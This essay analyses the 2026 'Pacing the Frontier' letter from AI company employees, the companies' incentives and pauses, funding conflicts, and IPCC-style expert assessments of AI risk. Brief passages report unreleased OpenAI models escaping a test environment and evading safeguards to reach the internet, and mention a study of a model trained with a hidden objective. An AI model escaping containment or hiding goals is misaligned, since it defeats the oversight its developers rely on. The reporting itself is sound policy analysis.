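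Some readers missed the difference between asking for a slowdown and asking for the tools to make one possible. CNN headlined its report *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), although the drafters had avoided that demand. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately reported a request for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

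Anthropic endorsed the letter on the day it came out, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google's statement to Bloomberg expressed a general commitment to safe development without mentioning the request. Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

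Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios. This makes the letter weaker evidence of what employees think independently of their employers. It also suggests that OpenAI's management did not expect the request to harm the company much.

### What the employees wanted

The wording was broad enough for people who disagreed about a slowdown to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping altogether and promised to fight any permanent pause.

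They also disagreed about who should act. Ball thought the United States and China could begin without a worldwide agreement. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to start by telling the public more about how they train and use their models. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design voluntary ways to pace themselves before the government got involved. But Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that coordination could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

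The number of signatories kept growing after publication. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324, among them Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's workforce had signed by the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
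| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask found the signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name and took the employee numbers from LinkedIn. Those numbers can include people who have left and omit people without a profile. They also include sales and office staff, who may never have heard of the letter before it came out. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, and Mowshowitz takes the figure to cover only Google DeepMind. If so, the 199 signatories include people from other parts of Google, whom the 10,219 leaves out, and the true share for DeepMind is lower than 1.9%.

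The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the percentages. Google's 199 signatories would have to come from a workforce of about 2,000, a fifth of Trask's figure, for its share to equal Anthropic's. But a higher share doesn't prove that Anthropic's employees were more worried. Their chief executive had signed, so they could be confident that signing was safe, and they may have seen more colleagues' names before deciding.

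### Objections and results

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the letter clause by clause. He welcomed its clear statement about automated AI research but thought the rest was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also objected that a reader could take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, even if a signatory took it to mean the end of humanity.

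Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred this version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He had a similar answer to Tim Fist, who noted that the letter neither specified interventions nor gave lawmakers convincing evidence of the risks. Mowshowitz agreed that both were missing but thought including them would have been a serious mistake.

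One reader of Mowshowitz's article doubted that the letter would work. This reader argued that employees have power over their managers, but that the letter was addressed to a government that didn't want to share control of AI with international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters are very useful because officials know they are not experts and need credible support before they act.

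By early December 2026 there were some preliminary results. The White House had announced an incident hotline with China and a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using them to pace development. Perplexity could become one of the technical tools the employees had asked for, but companies would first have to agree on a common test, because the result depends on the text and how a model divides it up.

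The United States still had no law for pacing AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, offered only "an early outline" of one. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It is hard to credit the letter with any of these steps, because OpenAI's escaped models had alarmed the same officials a week before it came out.

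### What each statement would cost

Company leaders have mostly signed the statements that would cost their companies least.

| Statement | Cost to a frontier company | Company leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training a model more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, but no leader of OpenAI or Google |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None specified | Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
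| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence until two conditions are met | No chief executive of an American frontier company |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | None at once, but possible limits on automated AI research later | Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer |

Musk fits the pattern, though not obviously. He had incorporated xAI earlier in March 2023 and had no model to compete with GPT-4, so a pause would have given him time to catch up.

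The prisoner's dilemma does not fully explain the refusals. The pause letter asked for a verifiable pause by all the key developers, the outcome worth 3 points to each company in the game. A company with those preferences should have welcomed it. The leaders who refused may have doubted that anyone could verify a pause, or feared that the public would expect them to stop first. They may also have thought in 2023 that a pause would do little for safety. Some of these leaders called for pacing in 2026, perhaps because more capable models had changed their minds.

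### Testing words against acts

Critics of the companies suspect less admirable motives. In September 2026, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress, and Altman agreed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf welcomed the admission that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

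David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that the two companies are the frontier and don't need anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture, the use of regulation to protect a company from competition. He added that they had a business reason to slow down anyway, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

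Sacks underestimates the dilemma, because both players in the game above race even though there are only two of them. But his challenge is useful, because outsiders learn more about a company when it makes a sacrifice than when it signs a statement. The evidence from lobbying, promises and pauses is mixed.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It covered any such developer doing business in the state, so it would have restrained OpenAI's main American rivals as well. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, nevertheless opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate instead. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he vetoed the bill.

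The companies and their leaders have also funded different approaches to AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group formed in 2025 to oppose strict state AI laws and promote a lighter national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman's donation is hard to reconcile with a strong wish for joint restraint. Anthropic's fits that wish better, but it would also make sense if the company expected to cope with regulation more easily than its competitors.

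The same month, Anthropic weakened a promise of its own. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The game predicts this of a sincere company, since slowing down alone scores zero. A company interested only in profit would also abandon an expensive promise. In either case, the company can rewrite the promise because no one else enforces it.

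OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another model evaded safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said the second pause came at "a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But a carmaker also stops production when the brakes fail, so a pause to repair a known fault is weak evidence of whether a company would slow down while its systems seemed to be working.

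OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff around the time heavy use of OpenAI's new model forced the company to stop accepting subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training might have freed some capacity for paying customers.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because Amodei said that it was not prompted by a security incident or a credible fear of one. The company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, however, and Amodei acknowledged that they would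 make up some of the lost time. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion by selling shares, so the announcement could not lower the price of that sale.

Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on its successors. He called this a small first step towards a speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Common Dreams reports that the law he proposed might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This is close to what one would expect from a company that wants joint restraint, can manage a short delay on its own, and worries about falling behind.

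Amodei's proposals for legislation are also hard to explain as regulatory capture alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws on most matters and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Still, large companies can spread the cost of audits over far more revenue than small ones, and Amodei loses nothing by stating a position that Congress may never adopt.

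The voluntary White House accord is the weakest test. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, so in the game's terms the penalty for racing is zero. Meta and xAI signed even though neither had publicly endorsed the employees' request.

Reputation and sincere concern can also work together. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, companies adopt some safeguards because they want to look good, and the safeguards may still work. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to exert this influence, and that this makes everyone else go faster.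 He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

A company that slows down can also lose customers. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had worried some of the start-ups that buy their models. Shared rules would reduce this risk, because customers could not switch to a faster American supplier. OpenAI's November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind their competitors.

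### Equity, careers and the right to warn

An employee's shares are a smaller obstacle to signing than they seem. Suppose someone owns $2 million of their employer's stock, and a slowdown would reduce its value by a fifth, or $400,000. If their signature raises the probability of a slowdown by one in 10,000, signing costs them $40 on average. They would risk a large loss by signing only if the employer could take the shares away. Owning shares may still make people less willing to believe that their work is dangerous.

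In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI expected departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign even though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause allowing it. The company released most former employees from the promise.

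Under such an agreement, the former employees who know the most about a company's safety problems have the most to lose by signing a statement about them. Readers can't see this pressure, because the people it affects aren't allowed to mention it.

Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for anyone who goes public after other methods have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly cover illegal conduct, and many risks of AI were not yet regulated.

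Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier company to give his name. Two years later he signed "Pacing the Frontier", as did hundreds of people from OpenAI. One of the OpenAI signatories, a well-known employee who posts online as "roon", signed under his real name but was listed under his alias because, he says, the organisers thought it would be cooler.

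OpenAI's employees may have become less afraid between 2024 and 2026, but the two letters also differed. The first criticised employers, while the second, which OpenAI helped to word, asked a government for help. The OpenAI employee who declined to sign the October 2025 superintelligence statement had told colleagues that they would face no professional penalty for signing. The openness of the 2026 letter supports that prediction for requests the company likes, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone who signed a call to stop the company's main work.

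Many more employees signed when their employer's value was at stake. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. That is over 90% of the staff, compared with Trask's figure of 3.3% for "Pacing the Frontier". Many probably admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. But employees were also waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. Their colleagues and managers gave them further reason to sign.

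### How company interests affect research

Companies have a commercial reason to study safety problems that also make their products less useful. ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying that alignment is fundamental to the company's plans because people need agents they can trust to do what they ask. Companies can therefore have reason to fund research on making models follow instructions even without a new law, but customers don't create the same demand for research on whether a company should build a model at all.

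To look for the effects of these incentives, Delaney, Guest and Williams's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into types of safety research, then assessed whether each type would improve a company's reputation, ease its regulatory burden or make its products more useful. It identified three neglected types that the companies seemed unlikely to take up: studying models deliberately built with flaws, making interactions among many AI systems safe, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

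Their forecast was partly wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of the first type, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other teams to discover it. Commercial incentives can make research on a subject less likely without ruling it out, especially when employees choose some of their own projects.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Few papers dealt with addictive features, copyright, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. Research on some of these topics could expose a company to lawsuits, though the pattern could also reflect the skills of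 the people it hires. Outsiders can't easily do this research because the companies hold most of the data on how people use their products.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge how much company interests distort research, since outsiders can't count papers that were never published. Some cases have become public. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru left Google after managers asked her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of Google employees. She says the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters reported the same month that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

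Delaying publication can protect a trade secret or keep a dangerous method from criminals, so it isn't always a sign of suppression. But other researchers can't tell which reason applies. They may repeat work a company has already done, or mistake the published successes for the whole result because they haven't heard about the failures.

Company money also reaches universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding could be established had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. It more likely affects which questions they study, since a professor who needs a company's computers or models will find some projects much easier than others.

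### Non-profit groups and their funders

Organisations that sell no AI products can still depend on companies that do. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. It revealed only the following month that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch later said it should have insisted on the right to tell them. People deciding whether to contribute had a reasonable interest in knowing about OpenAI's involvement, even if it did not make the problems worse.

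METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does use free access to their models and free computing credits. An evaluator that criticises a company too harshly might lose access to the models it evaluates. Sacks went further and claimed that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators inside companies would give the evaluators far more information, but it could make them more dependent on those companies unless the law guaranteed their access.

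Campaign groups need donations and press coverage, and a frightening claim usually attracts more of both than a careful estimate. Having many signatures also helps a group show donors that its campaign is working, which gives it a reason to prefer texts that many people will sign over texts that would change policy. Groups that criticise a company can also face legal demands. In 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on several non-profit critics, including Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home. OpenAI said it needed the information for its lawsuit against Musk.

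A few wealthy people provide much of the field's charitable money, and some of them have invested in frontier companies. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021 and also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A grantee might reasonably wonder whether either man wants to pay for criticism of Anthropic. But Tallinn signed the pause letter, and the institute he helped found has campaigned against the company's plans, which suggests that investing in a company doesn't always make a funder unwilling to support its critics.

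Anthropic's sale of shares could make this problem much larger. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that money may well go to AI safety. Groups that want Anthropic to stop developing frontier models would then be applying for grants from people who became rich by developing them. The donors could reduce the conflict by selling their shares before making grants, or by letting people with no stake in the company choose the recipients.

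## Joint assessments that record disagreement

A government that distrusts a signed statement because of its brevity or the signatories' employers can ask experts to write a full account of the evidence. Governments have done this for climate change since 1988 through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and people who want something similar for AI usually start from the IPCC's procedure.

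### How the climate panel writes a report

In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) requires the following steps:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline, and the member governments decide whether to go ahead with the report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau, whose members the panel elects, chooses among them and can add others. It aims for a range of scientific views and normally for at least two authors from developing countries.
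3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from published research. Where a rival view has significant scientific support, they must identify it and give the arguments for it.
4. Outside experts comment on the draft, normally for eight weeks. The authors revise it, and governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment again.
5. Two to four review editors per chapter, who took no part in writing it, check that the authors considered the comments and that genuine controversies appear in the text.
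6. Governments go through a short Summary for Policymakers line by line until they approve it. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating each sentence.

A joint assessment can take a lot of work. For one volume of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report, 152 lead authors dealt with over 30,000 written comments, and 113 governments approved the summary 39 months after the outline, according to slides on the website of UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research.

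The authors must also record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. If governments can't agree on a text, another principle, which the EPA (2016) reproduces, requires the panel to explain the differing views and, on request, record them.

In practice, these rights matter less than they seem. Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that hardly anyone issues the formal minority reports the rules allow for the summaries. A dissenter can usually get looser wording or a lower level of confidence instead, which is quicker and less conspicuous. But the panel publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies afterwards, so a patient reader can find out what happened to a particular objection.

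### Standard terms for uncertainty

Authors in different chapters need to mean the same thing by "likely". Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave them two scales. The first is for confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high". Authors arrive at it by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts (low, medium or high) separately. The second is for probability, where they can estimate one:

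| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Rating evidence separately from agreement helps readers see what kind of dispute exists. For example, an assessment might use these terms to rate the claim that filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data makes the model safer. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would mean that hardly anyone had tested the claim, so a government could pay for more tests. If the rating were "robust evidence, low agreement", researchers would have plenty of results but interpret them differently, and another test of the same kind might not help.

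Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Writing down their own estimates first would have helped the people with the bag of marbles, who copied one another's announcements.

Authors don't all apply the terms the same way. A survey of IPCC authors, *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts and followed it more often. "High confidence" may therefore mean something different in a chapter on rainfall than in one on migration.

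### Whether consensus hides the extremes

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) makes the criticism, which Bommasani acknowledges, that the IPCC's search for agreement plays down extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton, one of the four researchers who wrote it, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. He and his colleagues argued that policymakers fix on expected outcomes once these have numbers attached. The general credibility of climate science was no longer in doubt, so they thought governments needed a full account of the uncertainty more than a consensus.

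Their main example was sea level rise. That year's report projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but the figures excluded the possibility that ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster. Researchers had begun to see signs of this but couldn't yet model it.

*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in reply, called the criticism misleading and rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the report's authors to understate the danger. The report's summary partly supports the reply, because it stated that larger rises were possible and that nobody knew enough to set an upper limit. But it gave this warning much less prominence than the range, so a minister looking for a number would have found 59 centimetres, with the warning in the surrounding text.

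A lot can depend on how a group reports its views. In a hypothetical group of ten experts estimating the probability of a disaster, six say 1%, two say 5% and two say 30%.

| What the group reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| The most that all ten accept | At least 1% |
| The middle estimate (median) | 1% |
| The average | 7.6% |
| The full range | 1% to 30%, with two of the ten at 30% |

A government that would pay for protection against any risk above 5% would do nothing after reading either of the first two lines. The average isn't necessarily right either, since the two pessimists may be mistaken. But the government can learn only from the last line that its decision depends on whether they are mistaken, and that it should ask them for their reasons.

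An independent review in 2010 recommended reforms to the IPCC, and the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures in response. By then, Mastrandrea and colleagues had encouraged authors to report on the "tails", or improbable but severe outcomes. The 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The 2007 report had offered no such figure.

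Hulme would go further, with more voting, minority reports and formal surveys of experts' estimates. He cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached different conclusions from the same data. If that is normal, a panel's unanimity may sometimes reflect how it ran its discussion more than the evidence. Hulme thinks showing disagreement would strengthen the IPCC's authority. He may be right about readers who want to know how experts reached their view, but people who oppose climate policy have often used any sign of dissent as proof that scientists don't know.

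### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for an assessment of advanced AI. The second full edition of that assessment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a writing team of more than 30 people under Yoshua Bengio. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Bengio, and senior advisers, campaign groups and companies reviewed the draft. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses.

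Governments have much less power over this text than over the IPCC's summaries. They nominated advisers, but the writers, who made no policy recommendations, had full discretion over the content. The writers took up reviewers' comments "where appropriate". According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, or even of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it, so the writers don't have to find wording that everyone would sign. But the published account of the process describes no provision for minority reports, so an adviser whose objection the writers rejected would have to publish it elsewhere.

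The writers also involved people who disagree about how fast AI will change society. Sayash Kapoor, who expects gradual change, was in the writing group, and Eli Lifland, who expects very fast change, was an informal reviewer.

The writers reported a dispute about jobs without resolving it. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they found that AI had so far had no effect on overall employment, but that demand was falling for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree substantially about how many jobs AI will displace in the long run. Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, and others expect lasting falls in employment and wages. A short statement that AI does or doesn't threaten jobs would have lost the support of one group or the other. A labour minister reading the longer passage can see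 that the forecasts are more disputed than the present facts, and that employment figures for young workers are worth watching.

A passage on the pace of progress is less useful. The writers consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They say, for example, that shortages of data or energy could slow it, and that AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. Hardly anybody would object to this, but it rules out almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues evidently saw the problem, because for this edition they drew on scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

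They also narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The change leaves more space for each remaining risk, but it moves many of the Ethics camp's main concerns to other assessments, so fewer people may read about them alongside loss of control. Bengio and colleagues expected the new UN panel to cover these concerns.

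### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve for three years and are meant to be independent of governments and companies. Bengio chairs it with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

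The UN scientific panel's preliminary report covers far more ground than Bengio's other report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel linked chatbots that flatter their users to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and warned that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

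Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Oppenheimer and colleagues had criticised this kind of rule. The rule may have been sensible for a new body with four months to write, since one doubtful claim could have discredited the rest. But it makes warnings about extreme risks harder to include, because AI experts disagree most about those risks.

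The co-chairs still addressed those risks by describing what nobody knows. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% can accept this as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The statement is a good answer to a company that claims its systems are certain to be safe, but it is little help to an official deciding how much to spend on reducing the danger.

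### Forming a consensus at a conference

Bommasani, who helped write both editions of the Safety Report, thinks that work on forming a consensus is still missing. He distinguishes this from generating evidence, which researchers do when they run an experiment, and from synthesising it, which they do when they collect and compare many results. To form a consensus, experts who disagree argue about the evidence until more of them agree, or until they know exactly why they don't. The Safety Report can record a consensus that already exists, but in his view creating one is outside its role, and the synthesis already takes more than a hundred people many months.

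A synthesis of the evidence on which safety tests regulators should trust would list the tests, what each measures and who has criticised it. Forming a consensus would involve bringing the tests' designers and critics together and asking what result would change their minds.

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to do this. More than 16,000 people from many branches of AI attended in 2024, so he thinks researchers and governments would take the outcome seriously. Besides the working group, debates and surveys he proposes, he would like the conference to try a special track for papers that compare conflicting results or survey what researchers believe. He considers the international AI summits too political for this. He points out that Kamala Harris spoke in 2023 about threats to humanity and to individuals, while J.D. Vance said in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead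 of AI safety.

Some AI researchers expect the technology to replace all human labour within a few years, and others expect it to be important but ordinary. Bommasani points out that people with such different expectations can still agree on how to measure a risk. Bommasani also avoids questions that depend mainly on political outlook, such as whether governments should regulate AI at all, and prefers technical ones, such as which tests are reliable. This makes agreement more likely, but some technical questions aren't easy to separate from politics. For example, a reliable test for dangerous capabilities would expose some companies to new rules, so their researchers would have an interest in finding fault with it.

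Bommasani concedes that many company employees attend NeurIPS and help lead it, and that the conference depends heavily on industry money. He thinks the organisers can manage these conflicts of interest much as they do for papers, by keeping conflicted reviewers away from the submission. But that rule works because someone else can review the paper. When a question affects every frontier company, excluding their employees would remove many of the people who know most about it, and the conference can't exclude sponsors whose money it needs. The organisers could at least publish the survey results separately for company and university researchers. If the two groups gave similar answers, outsiders would have less reason to suspect that the companies had bought the consensus.

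### Opponents who write together

Two widely read texts from April 2025 gave very different forecasts for AI. In "AI 2027", the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors described a future in which AI systems automate AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expected AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Later that year, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor for the magazine Asterisk about the views they shared.

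Much of their agreement is conditional. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can match people at all intellectual work, and that strong AGI would be far from normal if it arrived in the near future. An author can accept the second claim whether they think strong AGI will probably arrive within a decade or think this very unlikely. The 22-word extinction statement has no such condition, so anyone who signed it seemed to be accepting that the danger was real.

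They also listed policies and said how far they agreed on them. They all thought that companies should be more open about their systems and accept outside audits, that nobody should yet put AI in control of critical infrastructure, and that governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors inside one company. Narayanan, who had criticised the extinction statement for naming no action, could support several actions here without conceding that a catastrophe was near.

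The essay is useful because its authors are known opponents. A joint request for audits from Narayanan and Kokotajlo is harder to dismiss as the product of one school of thought. But the two chose each other and speak only for themselves. Someone who thinks "AGI" is a marketing term, as some critics on the Ethics side do, would find little common ground in an essay built around the term.

A longer text also allows a large group to discuss dates, whereas the extinction statement gave none. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers from companies and universities published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. An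 author can accept that sentence without believing the forecast, because it only describes what some extrapolations suggest.

This caution makes the claim harder to test, since the authors won't have been wrong if mid-2028 passes without such systems. Even so, readers learn which trend to watch and roughly when, and other researchers can repeat the calculation with new data. Exame's headline leaves out most of this and is about as vague as a one-sentence statement.

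### Agreeing on how to check claims

Navaie found no outside checks in ten alignment papers and proposes that researchers agree on standards of proof while leaving the conclusions open. The proposed code has eight principles, which include publishing plans and data, reporting failures as well as successes, keeping a running list of unknowns, and getting at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. A reviewer would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle, using only the paper and its linked materials.

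The two groups that disagree about filtering training data could both adopt this code. Each would announce in advance what result would count against its method, then let the other try to extract dangerous knowledge from its model or trick the model into giving a harmful answer. They might still disagree about the result, but both would regard it as fair.

Some findings are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. The code lets researchers withhold material if they list what is missing, give the reason, explain how a qualified person could get access, and say when they will reconsider. A high score would mean that outsiders can check the evidence for the claim that a system is safe, not that the system is safe.

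Navaie also reports a trial on eight papers, in which agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for such a small trial, but it shows only that people can apply the code consistently, not that papers with high scores are more often right. Papers on attacking models scored higher on scepticism, since attacking is their subject. Almost no paper kept a structured record of its uncertainties.

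One of the principles could revive the disagreement about AI risk. Navaie wants the evidence for a safety claim to be stronger when the possible harm is more severe, as in aviation, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Navaie doesn't propose that figure for AI, because nobody has the failure statistics needed to calculate such a rate. But someone who thinks AI could cause extinction will demand far more evidence than someone who considers extinction fanciful, and both will be following the code. Researchers would have to agree on how severe the harm could be before they could agree on how much evidence is enough.

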